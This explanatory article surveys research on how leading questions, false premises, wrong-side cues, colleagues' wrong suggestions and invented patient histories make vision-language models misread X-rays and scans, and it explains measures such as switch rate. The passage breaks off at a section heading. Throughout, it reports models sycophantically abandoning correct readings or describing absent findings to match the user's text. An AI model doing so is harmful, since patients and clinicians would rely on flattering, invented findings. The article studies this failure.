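# How leading questions and misleading clinical histories change what AI models report on medical images

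## How a model reads an image together with text, and how misleading is measured

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text together and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way, as do some smaller models trained specifically on medical images. In radiology, which uses X-rays and scans to diagnose disease, the image usually comes with a question, and often with a note on the patient's symptoms, an earlier report or a colleague's opinion. Any of these can be wrong or irrelevant, and the model may then report a disease that is not there or abandon a correct reading.

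Suppose a doctor uploads a normal chest X-ray and asks what it shows. The model correctly answers that the lungs are clear and that there is no fluid around them. In a new session, the doctor uploads the same X-ray and asks how large the left pleural effusion is (an effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall). This question presupposes an effusion, and a misled model answers that it is small. The model may add that the effusion blunts the angle between the diaphragm and the ribs, which is the sign a radiologist would look for.

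### How image and words become one input

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it turns into lists of numbers. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. To make such a model accept images, developers attach an image encoder, a second network that turns an image into numbers. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) defines vision-language models by this pairing, and *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a radiology model, describes the same design.

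In the common design, the encoder divides the film into a grid of small squares and produces a list of numbers for each. A small connecting network converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The film becomes extra tokens, often several hundred, in the same sequence as the question's tokens. Designs differ in the details, and the companies behind the largest models publish little about theirs.

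Inside the language model, each layer updates every token's numbers with a weighted mixture of other tokens' numbers, and training sets the rule for the weights. The probability that the model writes "small" therefore depends both on the squares that cover the base of the left lung and on the words "how large is the effusion". The same arithmetic applies to both, and the architecture has no built-in preference for the image when the two conflict, though a developer can train a model to have one.

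Ordinary training may not supply it either. *Sage-Med* (2026), a report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on a new medical model, describes how its developers filtered 232.8 million candidate records for the first stage of training. One filter flagged descriptions that did not agree with their images. This is a sensible way to teach a model what pneumonia looks like, but it probably also means that the model is trained on few cases in which text and image contradict each other, and so gets little practice at choosing between them.

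This design does not guarantee that the image affects the answer. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They kept a yes-or-no question fixed and replaced the film with another patient's, chosen so that the correct answer reversed. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered Yes whatever the film showed. Three others responded to the image but changed only 48% to 54% of their previously correct answers. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that, among commercial models, Gemini 3 Pro used the exam's images well, Claude models gained modestly from them, and GPT-5.1 did not score significantly better with the images than without.

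### The kinds of misleading input

Misleading context is any text or extra image that is supplied with the image under study and points to a wrong reading. It takes several forms, and a good reader should respond to them differently.

A leading question suggests its own answer through its wording, as in the effusion example. It usually contains a false premise, which is something the question assumes but the image contradicts. The premise may concern a finding, an organ, or the side of the body (laterality). The correct response is to reject it. A stated opinion leaves the question open but adds somebody's view, for instance that a colleague thinks the film shows pneumonia. Agreeing with a user's stated view against the evidence is called sycophancy. It can be hard to distinguish from reasonable deference, because a specialist's opinion is some evidence about what a film shows.

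The clinical history is the text sent with an image about the patient's symptoms, past illness and the reason for the examination. A false history, invented or taken from another patient, can mislead without describing the image at all. It makes one disease look more likely than it is, and the reader finds what the history led them to expect. A true history can mislead in the same way. For example, a patient with known cancer can also catch pneumonia, and the text then contains no error for the model to detect.

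Clinical histories can also help models, so ignoring them altogether would be a poor remedy for misleading ones. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 180 images, first with only the question "What is the most likely diagnosis?" and then with the patient's age, sex and main complaint added. Accuracy rose from 10.6% to 24.0%, although some correct diagnoses became wrong. The models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so the absolute figures are out of date. Radiologists also rely on the history, which can help or mislead them.

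Unlike all of these, disagreement comes after the model has answered. The model gives a correct reading, and the user replies that the reading is wrong. The token sequence now contains the earlier answer followed by the objection, and the model produces its next answer from both.

### Three measures, and 100 invented films

Image-only accuracy is the share of cases a model reads correctly from the image with no informative text. The switch rate looks only at those correct cases and asks how many go wrong once the misleading context is there:

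$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{cases right without the context and wrong with it}}{\text{cases right without the context}}$$

A suggestion-aligned error is a wrong reading that matches the one the context suggested. Researchers usually report these errors as a share of the switched cases. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026), a benchmark of chest X-rays with reliable and misleading context, uses the last two measures in this form, under slightly different names.

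In a hypothetical test, a model labels 100 films, each with one correct label from a list of twelve. It labels 60 correctly from the films alone, so its image-only accuracy is 60%. The experimenter then adds a note to every film suggesting a particular wrong label. The model now mislabels 24 of the 60 films it first got right, so the switch rate is 24/60, or 40%. In 18 of those 24, it gives the label suggested in the note, so 75% of the switched errors are suggestion-aligned. The model also correctly labels 4 of the 40 films it first got wrong, so its accuracy with the note is (36 + 4)/100, or 40%. Accuracy falls by only 20 points, although 24 correct readings were lost, because the 4 newly correct readings offset part of the loss.

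The 40% still overstates the note's effect, because some of the 60 correct answers would have changed anyway. The experimenter can estimate how many by asking the neutral question again. If 6 of the 60 are wrong the second time, the background rate is 10%, and the note accounts for roughly the other 30 points.

Lucky guesses are one reason for a background rate, and their effect can be large. Lee and colleagues had models choose among twelve labels for 240 films. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision got 20 right, exactly the average expected from random choice, so its switch rate may reflect only guessing. GPT-5.5 got 73 right (30.4%). If it recognized some films and guessed at random on the rest, it recognized about 58 of those 73 and guessed about 15 correctly. If a harmless change to the input made it guess again on those 15, it would get about 14 wrong, giving a switch rate of 19% without any misleading.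 Real models do not guess evenly across labels, so this is only a rough estimate. Lee and colleagues ran each model once per condition, and they acknowledge that their method cannot rule out lucky correct answers.

The share of suggestion-aligned errors helps distinguish following the suggestion from switching answers at random. A model that switched at random among eleven wrong labels would pick the suggested one about 9% of the time, so a share like 75% is hard to explain by chance. The measure is useless for yes-or-no questions because they have only one wrong answer.

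A second reason is that a model can give different answers to identical requests. This can happen even when experimenters set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to zero. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave differing labels to 16.3% of 43 video clips over three runs at temperature zero. The causes are general, so they could affect answers about X-rays as well as home videos. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a paper on removing patient identifiers from medical notes, lists them: rounding that depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers, requests that run on different hardware, and a change in one early token that alters everything after it.

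Repeating the exact same question can also underestimate how often answers change without a misleading cue. A model that always answers the same prompt the same way will repeat its lucky guesses, which change only when the wording does. A stricter control therefore rewords the question without suggesting an answer, or adds a neutral note as long as the misleading one. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), neutral rewording flipped 23 of 158 yes-or-no answers about chest X-rays, or 14.6%. Extra training cut that to 4.4% but barely changed accuracy (84.2% before, 82.3% after), so a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

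Lee and colleagues also tested context that was meant to be reliable, such as the patient's own history and earlier film. On average, models still changed 28.8% of their correct answers. Some of this context may not have fitted the current film well, so the figure can't be treated as a pure background rate, but it suggests that misleading context doesn't cause every switch that follows it.

### Readier to say "abnormal", or worse at telling

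Sensitivity is the share of abnormal films that a reader calls abnormal. Specificity is the share of normal films that the reader calls normal. A reader can score high on either one by always giving the same answer. *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography* reports sensitivities from 39.6% to 99.6% for five models on 50 wrist films that all showed a fracture. A program that printed "fracture" each time would have scored 100%. Lotfinia and colleagues report that a language model given no image scored 91.8% on a set of questions where every finding was present, because it nearly always answered Yes. Their remedy is balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for any reader who always gives the same answer.

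When a leading question raises the number of false alarms, two different things may have happened. The reader may need less evidence than before to say "abnormal", or may have become worse at telling the two kinds of film apart. Signal detection theory separates them. It treats each film as producing some amount of evidence for disease, and the reader as saying "abnormal" whenever the amount passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where $H$ is the share of abnormal films called abnormal (the sensitivity), $FA$ is the share of normal films called abnormal (one minus the specificity), and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve:

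$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(FA)\bigr)$$

The first quantity, $d'$, measures how well the reader tells the films apart. The second, $c$, is the threshold, and a negative value means a reader quick to say "abnormal". An invented set of 50 abnormal and 50 normal films shows the difference:

| Reader | Abnormal films called abnormal | Normal films called abnormal | $d'$ | $c$ |
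|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Readier to say "abnormal" | 46 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 1.66 | −0.58 |
| Worse at telling | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 1.05 | 0 |

The reader who is more willing to report a finding raises more false alarms than the reader who is worse at telling normal films from abnormal ones, even though the first reader's ability to tell them apart has barely declined. An experiment that used only normal films would record the false alarms but couldn't show whether they came from a greater willingness to report findings or a reduced ability to tell the films apart.

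An experiment that always suggests the wrong answer pushes the reader toward "abnormal" on normal films and toward "normal" on abnormal ones. If each push moves only the threshold, by the same amount as in the table, the reader calls 30 of the 50 abnormal films and 20 of the 50 normal films abnormal. Pooling these results gives a $d'$ of about 0.5, which looks like a large loss of ability even though the reader gets as much information from each film as before. To distinguish a shift in threshold from a loss of ability, an experimenter has to make the same suggestion on normal and abnormal films.

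### Unaided reading in 2026

Without misleading text, the best general models have come close to radiologists on some tests and trailed clearly on others. RadLE 2.0, a set of 200 cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, rewards confident correct answers and penalizes confident wrong ones. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, though Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists on plain accuracy. On the first version of the test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% and board-certified radiologists 83%, as Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based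 Radiology Cases*, the same model scored 74.5% on its first answers to 94 cases, against a human average of 56.8%. The open-weight models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested scored 50% to 73% on a balanced set of chest X-rays, where two radiologists scored 86% and 82%. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven leading systems on 32 real cases, each with a known trap, and found that the models stop reading an image at the first finding. Among the newest models, GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 51.24% in *Sage-Med* on 13 private benchmarks from hospitals and other institutions, while a much smaller specialist model from the laboratory behind the report averaged 57.72%. Those averages mix many tasks and are not rates of correct diagnosis. The same report found that larger models improved mainly at handling text and much less at reading images.

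## Questions that assume an absent finding or the wrong side

Large tests tend to use yes-or-no questions about whether a finding is present, because a program can write and mark thousands of them. Leading questions, which assume the finding is present, test more directly for the danger that a model will accept a false premise, but they need more work from doctors.

### ProbMed and its paired questions

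*Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProbMed, a set of 57,132 yes-or-no questions on 6,303 images. The images are X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans of the chest, brain, abdomen and spine, and about half are chest X-rays. Most came from published medical papers, and GPT-4 extracted each abnormality and its position from their captions. The rest came from a public collection of chest X-rays that already had disease labels and boxes drawn around the abnormalities.

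A program used this information to write questions whose correct answer is yes, such as whether the image shows the finding in its caption. It then wrote matching questions whose correct answer is no by inserting a randomly chosen finding, position, organ or type of scan. A model earns credit for an image only if it answers every question in a category correctly, both yes and no.

The reason for pairing is simple arithmetic. A model that always says yes scores 100% on questions about real findings, 0% on questions about invented ones, and so 0% on pairs. Someone tossing a coin has the same 50% average but gets both questions in a pair right a quarter of the time. In general, a reader who ignores the image and says yes with probability $p$ gets a pair right with probability

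$$p\,(1-p)$$

This is highest, at 25%, when $p$ is one half, and it falls to 9% when $p$ is 0.9. A model that scores below the coin therefore probably leans heavily toward one answer, and its low score doesn't mean that its answers carry less information than a coin flip.

Yan and colleagues ran twelve models. The table gives six of them, with every figure a percentage:

| Reader | Single questions, averaged | All questions in a category right | Findings only | Positions only |
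|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50 | 32.13 | 35.67 | 36.48 |
| GPT-4o | 76.31 | 55.60 | 29.30 | 24.06 |
| GPT-4V | 75.70 | 55.28 | 35.19 | 22.40 |
| Gemini Pro | 75.08 | 55.08 | 27.93 | 17.54 |
| LLaVA-Med-v1.5 | 68.41 | 40.19 | 21.91 | 11.63 |
| CheXagent | 58.70 | 30.61 | 28.52 | 7.48 |
| LLaVA-v1 | 55.82 | 19.30 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

Random guessing scores above 25% on findings and positions because some images have only one question in the category, presumably normal images with no real finding to ask about. Across all twelve models, accuracy fell by an average of 27.78 points when the models also had to answer the questions about invented items correctly. GPT-4o lost 20.71 points but still did well overall because it recognized the type of scan 97.42% of the time. On findings and positions, GPT-4o, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro all scored below random guessing.

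A smaller test in the same paper shows more clearly how models get such scores. Yan and colleagues took 118 questions whose correct answer was yes from VQA-RAD, an older dataset, and wrote an opposite question for each by hand. Based on their percentages, LLaVA-v1 got both questions right in 30 pairs, exactly one right in 87, and both wrong in one. Random guessing would match its 25.42% score on pairs, but would also get both questions wrong in about 30 pairs. When the correct answers are opposite, getting exactly one right means giving the same answer twice (or declining to answer one of the questions). So LLaVA-v1 mostly repeated its answer, and when it did change its answer, it was almost always right. GPT-4o got both right in 65 pairs, one right in 35, and neither in 18.

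In signal detection terms, much of LLaVA-v1's failure on these pairs looks like a threshold for answering yes that is set too low, rather than an inability to tell the cases apart. Accepting something invented accounted for 59.69% of Gemini Pro's errors on findings and 76.68% of its errors on positions. GPT-4V leaned the other way on findings, where its errors more often came from denying something real (51.69%) than from accepting something invented (42.12%). The published figures for GPT-4V on positions repeat Gemini Pro's figures on findings, probably because of a copying error, and are best ignored.

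The answer key has weaknesses too. A medical postdoc and a medical graduate student checked 1,090 of the questions and found 97.79% correct, which is good for a machine-generated set. But a caption describes what the image was meant to show and may leave out other findings, so a few "invented" findings may really be there. A careful model could lose some points this way, though hardly enough to explain a score of 29%.

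Weak image perception seems to account for some of the remaining errors. When Yan and colleagues had models describe the image before answering, LLaVA-Med-v1.5's accuracy rose from 40.19% to 54.55%, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.55 points. Giving the open-weight models a description written by GPT-4o raised their accuracy by an average of 9.44 points.

The ProbMed scores are out of date because later models have surpassed GPT-4o, the best of the twelve tested. The test described next compares GPT-4o with some of those later models on the same questions. Part of it inverts a question so that the correct answer changes, as ProbMed does, but with five options instead of two. GPT-4o got 45.8% of the inverted questions right, GPT-5.5 68.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 83.1%, compared with 90.7% for a radiologist. Newer models have closed most of the gap with the radiologist on questions that ask without assuming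 anything false.

### When the question takes the finding for granted

*Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) introduced the Med-HallMark benchmark, an early attempt to test models with questions that assume something false. It contains 1,320 of these "counterfactual" questions. The researchers first put ordinary questions to LLaVA-Med, an open-weight medical model, and had doctors check the answers. They then gave GPT-4 the questions that LLaVA-Med had answered correctly, along with the right answers, and had it write versions that conflict with the facts. Another language model reworded these to produce more questions. The design is sensible for testing LLaVA-Med, because any counterfactual question it gets wrong is about a case it read correctly when asked the ordinary question.

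The scoring is more debatable. Three doctors graded errors by how much harm they could do, on a scale where a correct statement scores 1.0. Inventing a lesion on a normal image scores 0.0, the worst grade. An error induced by a confusing prompt scores 0.6, which is milder than getting a lesion's size wrong (0.4). A model that describes a tumor on a normal scan because the question mentioned one seems to fit both the 0.0 and 0.6 categories, but the prompt's role doesn't make the error less harmful to the patient. The main results also pool the counterfactual questions with the ordinary ones, so they don't show how often any model corrected a false premise.

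In *MedVIGIL*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how models answer questions that assume something the image contradicts. They assembled 300 cases from public collections, each with one ordinary question. Two radiologists wrote two further questions of this kind for each case, and a third, more senior radiologist reviewed them. For example, one brain scan shows several small strokes in the cerebellum, and the question asks for the approximate size of the hemorrhage in the brainstem. A fourth radiologist, who worked at another hospital and had not helped build the test, answered all the questions under the same conditions as the models.

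Each question had five options, the last of which, E, was that the premise was wrong. For the brain scan, Claude Opus 4.7 and the fourth radiologist chose E, while GPT-4o chose a size in millimeters.

The table shows the share of ordinary questions answered correctly and the share of false premises corrected. The last column covers only the 118 cases that depend on whether a finding is present.

| Reader | Ordinary question right | False premise corrected | Corrected, presence of a finding |
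|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3% | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7% | 78.0% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0% | 77.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0% | 71.2% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 63.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 47.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.3% | 37.2% | 25.0% |

The overall rates make the models look better than they should, because nearly a quarter of the cases concern simple matters, such as the type of scan, and models rarely accepted false premises there. When the false premise was about whether a finding was present, GPT-5.5 accepted it more often than it corrected it. GPT-5.5 also corrected fewer false premises than GPT-5.4, even though it is newer and better at the ordinary questions, so skill at reading images evidently doesn't fully carry over to correcting false premises.

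A high correction rate also doesn't prove that a model used the image. Jiang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro the same questions without any images, and it corrected 62.2% of the false premises, far more than GPT-4o did with the images. But it answered only 1.7% of the ordinary questions correctly, presumably because it chose the refusal nearly every time. The two columns therefore have to be read together. Claude Opus 4.7 scores higher than the other models in both, but some way below the radiologist.

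GPT-4o's accuracy on the ordinary questions dropped from 59.3% to 6.3% without the images, so it was using them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model accepts the false premise even though it uses the image.

Jiang and colleagues don't report a switch rate, the share of correctly read cases on which a model fails the false-premise question, but their totals set a minimum. GPT-4o got the ordinary question wrong in 40.7% of cases and failed 53.0% of the false-premise questions. Even if it failed the false-premise question on every case it had misread, the other 12.3 percentage points must have come from cases it had read correctly, so its switch rate was at least 21%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 16% for GPT-5.5 and only about 1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The true rates are probably a good deal higher, because nothing suggests that the models failed the false-premise question on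 every case they had misread.

The format could bias the results in either direction. Including option E hints to the model that the premise may be wrong, which a doctor typing a question into a chat window wouldn't do. But the models also had to reply with a single letter and had their reasoning modes switched off, so they couldn't work through the image before answering. Jiang and colleagues leave the effect of reasoning to later work. Their testing ended in early May 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since.

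A more recent test gives quite different results for some of the same models. In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities*, Cao and Peng (2026) wrote 250 questions with a false assumption built in and 250 that state a false clinical claim. Besides X-rays, CT and MRI, they used ECGs and microscope slides of tissue. GPT-4o handled 83.2% of the built-in assumptions correctly, compared with 47.0% in MedVIGIL. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, handled 92.0% correctly. LLaVA-Med scored 0.0%, although a model of the same family and size had corrected 57.0% in MedVIGIL.

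Differences this large in correction rates can't all come from the models, because the questions also vary in difficulty. A false premise can be obvious, such as the wrong organ, or subtle, such as the wrong lobe, and the answer options can make the right response easy or hard to identify. MedVIGIL's radiologists wrote their false premises to be clinically realistic, which probably makes them harder to catch. A correction rate therefore describes how a model performs on a particular set of questions and shouldn't be treated as a general property of the model.

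The comparison within Cao and Peng's own test is more informative. Most of the ten models did worse when the falsehood was stated openly than when it was built into the question as an assumption, and the rest did about as badly. On stated claims, GPT-4o fell to 34.4% and Qwen3-VL-8B to 38.0%, while MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, scored 2.4% on built-in assumptions and 2.0% on stated claims. The two sets of questions are not matched item by item, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

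### Models that deny what is there

The wording of the answer options can also make a model deny a finding that is present. In *CXR-ContraBench*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models which listed finding was present on a chest X-ray. The options were the true finding, its negation and one other finding, for instance "Consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air), "No consolidation" and "Atelectasis" (partly collapsed lung).

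On 235 such questions, MedGemma-4B chose the negation of the true finding 153 times, or 65%. Qwen2.5-VL, a general open-weight model, did so equally often. The larger MedGemma-27B did so 105 times, GPT-4o 25 times, and LLaVA-Med never. When Fang and colleagues repeated the test on 135,754 questions from the same public collection of X-rays, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL still chose the negation more than 62% of the time.

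A control built from the same collection tested whether the word "No" was responsible. It kept the same question, but every option named a finding without negation, one present and two absent. Models that had often chosen the negated option could often pick the right finding here.

These reversals are partly a failure to follow the question, since "No consolidation" cannot be the answer to which finding is present, whatever the film shows. A simple rule that changes the model's answer from "No X" to "X" when the question asks for a present finding raised MedGemma-4B's score from 31.49% to 96.60% without using the film.

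The test shows that models choose a statement that contradicts the image, but not that they recognized the finding first. The true finding is the only one that appears on the list twice, once plain and once negated, so a reader could guess which finding the question is about without seeing the image. The second figure therefore doesn't establish that MedGemma saw the right finding nearly every time and was wrong only about whether it was present.

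Asking the models to reason step by step reduced some of these reversals but did not eliminate them. It also increased contradictions on several companion questions, which ask what is absent.

Together with the results on false premises, these results are hard to explain by a simple tendency to say yes. The same small MedGemma accepted almost every invented finding in Cao and Peng's questions but denied real findings in two thirds of Fang and colleagues' questions. A lower threshold for disease can't produce both results, but a pull toward certain wordings could, since it would act in whichever direction the text pointed. LLaVA-Med made no reversals, which may be because of the tendency to answer Yes that Lotfinia and colleagues found in a model of the same family. That tendency would prevent reversals here but lead to errors on false premises.

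### Left and right

Radiologists view a chest X-ray as though the patient were facing them, so the patient's left is on the viewer's right. CT and MRI slices across the body follow the same convention. Reports and requests always name the patient's side, so a heart that appears toward the right of the picture is described as being on the left, its normal position.

This makes a wrong side an unusual false premise. To catch it, a model has to find the abnormality, work out which side of the patient it is on, and compare that with the side named in the question. If the model confuses left and right at the second step, it will accept the wrong side without having deferred to the user. An experiment would have to report a switch rate for sides to isolate the effect of the user's wording.

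The main tests include no such experiment. The closest is a single worked case from MedVIGIL, a chest film showing a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) at the top of the right lung. The misleading question is "How large is the left apical pneumothorax?", and the correct option is that the pneumothorax is on the right. GPT-4o gave a size for the left side, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the premise.

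Even in this one success, GPT-5.5 may have rejected the left-sided premise without having detected the right-sided finding. In a separate run on the same film, Jiang and colleagues asked five times whether there was a pneumothorax at the top of the right lung. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the correct option every time, while GPT-5.5 chose the same wrong one every time.

MedVIGIL's false premises include other wrong sides, but Jiang and colleagues score all false premises together and give no separate rate for wrong sides. They also tested every case with its image mirrored, changing the correct answer only where it depended on the side. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 78.7% to 72.3%, GPT-5.5 from 75.0% to 66.7% and the radiologist from 95.3% to 90.7%. Nobody told the models a wrong side in that test, so it doesn't measure whether they would accept one. ProbMed's questions about positions are closer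 to such a test, but they ask about a place instead of asserting it, and many of the places are not sides. How often a model goes along with a user who names the wrong side is unknown, and it can't be inferred from the overall rates for false premises.

#### Anatomical names and the pull of the textbook

There is better evidence on why models might miss a wrong side. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) randomly rotated and mirrored 4,878 abdominal CT slices and asked models about the relative position of two organs, such as whether the left kidney is below the stomach. They told the models to answer from the image, not from knowledge of anatomy. All four models tested, including GPT-4o, answered about half the questions correctly, which is chance level.

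They then marked the left-right questions a second time. Instead of comparing each answer with the slice, they compared it with where the organs lie in a normal body:

| Model | Correct by the image | Correct by textbook anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 75.7% |
| Pixtral | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| Janus Pro | 49.0% | 49.3% |

Because the slices were turned at random, the textbook answer matches the image only about half the time. A model that relies on memorized anatomy will therefore usually agree with the textbook but match the image only at chance, as GPT-4o did. Pixtral showed the same pattern more weakly. Wolf and colleagues found no strong evidence either way for Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro, which also struggled to identify the higher of two markers on a blank white image.

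The more convincing evidence comes from a change of wording. Wolf and colleagues marked the two organs with letters and asked about them by both name and letter, such as whether the left kidney (A) is below the stomach (B). GPT-4o answered 59.7% correctly. When they dropped the names and asked only whether A is below B, it answered more than 85% correctly. The letters marked the organs' positions in both versions, so difficulty recognizing the organs can't explain the difference. The anatomical names themselves made the model rely less on the image.

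These figures don't carry over directly to clinical use, because the models are from 2024 and early 2025 and hospitals don't rotate their scans at random. On an ordinary scan, the liver is usually where textbook anatomy places it. The exceptions are rare patients whose organs are mirrored and cases where surgery or a tumor has moved them. Textbook anatomy also can't indicate the side of a pneumothorax or a fracture, since either can occur on both sides. For those findings, the word "left" in the question may be the only cue besides the image. It remains to be tested whether models follow that word as GPT-4o followed the organ names.

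#### How often the paperwork names the wrong side

People mix up left and right often enough for wrong-side questions to matter. In *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies*, Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025) had a radiologist check 10,000 real X-ray reports from three hospital branches in Taiwan, all for examinations where the doctor's order specified a side. Of these reports, 120 (1.20%) contradicted the order or themselves about the side. The rate was 1.47% for reports covering several examinations and 0.57% for those covering one.

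The count is conservative because the radiologist compared texts without looking at the images and counted ambiguous cases as correct. A report that consistently placed a lung tumor on the wrong side would have counted as correct. The sample left out examinations whose orders didn't specify a side, so the 1.20% doesn't apply to radiology reports in general.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, found at least one error within the text of 4.6% of 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Confusing left and right was one of the five kinds of error they counted, so it affected fewer than 4.6% of the reports. Drafts probably contain more errors than final reports. According to *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, "right" and "left" are among the four words that supervisors most often change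 in trainee radiologists' drafts, whatever the specialty or type of scan.

These figures all describe reports, which a model might receive as a patient's earlier history. The text most likely to accompany a new image is the request, and how often requests contain these errors is less certain. Weng and colleagues describe a screening program that other researchers built to catch wrong-side orders by comparing the side on the order with the doctor's free-text history. Hospitals' need for such a program suggests the mistake is familiar, but it doesn't show how many wrong-side requests reach the person or model reading the image.

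## A colleague's wrong suggestion and an invented patient story

Besides naming the wrong side, the text sent with an image can name the wrong disease or describe symptoms that point to one. Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, tested both on images that a model had already diagnosed correctly. Their first version compared how much GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, gained from images and from true text. A revision in November 2024 added other models and the tests with misleading text. *Nature Communications* published the work in June 2026, with results for a newer model.

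### One image and five options

The images come from the Image Challenge, a weekly online quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each item has an image, a question and five possible answers, one of them correct. Some questions are as short as "What is the diagnosis?", while others describe the patient. The questions range from 4 to 128 words and average 28.5, according to *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics* (Kaczmarczyk, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2024).

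Buckley and colleagues gave 945 of these items to GPT-4V Turbo in three forms. It answered 37% correctly from the image alone, 48% from the text alone and 63% from both. Random guessing would score 20%. The text-only figure is probably a little low, because the model often declined to answer when the question contained no information, and refusals counted as errors.

One skin case shows how a few words can determine a model's answer. According to the question, the patient had recently come from Pakistan and had lesions that neither itched nor felt numb. Given only the image, GPT-4V chose scrofula, a tuberculous infection of the lymph nodes. Given only the text, it chose leprosy, the correct diagnosis, partly because leprosy is more common in parts of Pakistan. It chose leprosy again when given both.

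Newer models do even better without the image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 scored 80.9% on the quiz with the images and 67.6% without them. On 175 items that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without the image. When Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options in these items with unrelated ones from other items, its score fell to 20.0%, which is chance. The original options had apparently helped GPT-5 pick the right answer, perhaps because the quiz is public and the items were in the model's training data.

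Memory of this kind doesn't seem to explain GPT-4V Turbo's results. It scored 89% on items that appeared after its training data ended, compared with 79% on 273 items from the preceding five years or so, though there were only 35 of the newer items.

### What the misleading text did

To test misleading text, Buckley and colleagues used the 348 cases that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone. In one trial, they added a fictional colleague's suggestion of a wrong option. In the other, they added a short fictional patient vignette that GPT-4 had written to fit a wrong option. They tried all four wrong options for each case, so each trial produced 1,392 answers.

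With the colleague's suggestion, accuracy fell from 100% to 27%. The model chose the colleague's option 68% of the time and another wrong option 5.2% of the time. The switch rate was therefore 73%, and about 93% of the switched answers matched the suggestion, compared with the 25% expected if the model had switched at random among four wrong options.

The vignette lowered accuracy more than the colleague's remark did, to 6.8%, and the model most often gave the disease that the vignette suggested. This is probably because the remark offered only a conclusion, while the vignette supplied symptoms and circumstances that would be evidence if they were true. A doctor who believed the vignette might reasonably change her diagnosis too. The result is still worrying, because a hospital can attach the wrong patient's history to an image, and the model rarely detected the mismatch.

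Buckley and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 29% for accuracy with the colleague's suggestion. This is probably too narrow, since it matches the interval for 1,392 independent answers, and four answers about the same image are not independent. Treating the experiment as only 348 observations would widen the interval to roughly 22% to 32%, which makes no important difference.

In one case they show, a chest X-ray with an obvious finding, the model followed the wrong suggestion every time. In another, the image showed a Becker's nevus, a harmless brown patch of skin that often grows hair. The model considered the colleague's suggestion, ruled it out and chose Becker's nevus as the better match. So it could overrule a colleague, at least when the image was distinctive enough. We can't tell from two selected examples whether the model resists wrong suggestions more often on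 skin photographs than on X-rays.

The 2026 version reports that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that reasons before it answers, fell from 84% to 28% with misleading text. The 84% is a measured score, whereas GPT-4V Turbo started at 100% only because Buckley and colleagues had discarded every case it got wrong. If both of o3's scores cover the same cases, it lost at least two thirds of its correct answers. Reasoning first evidently didn't prevent the drop. But o3 is no longer a current model, and its score is weak evidence of how often the models of late 2026 would be misled.

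Gu and colleagues did nearly the reverse, keeping the text of 40 quiz items but replacing each image with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read, but the drops fit the idea that these models sometimes settle on an answer that the image no longer supports.

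### How much of the fall the suggestion explains

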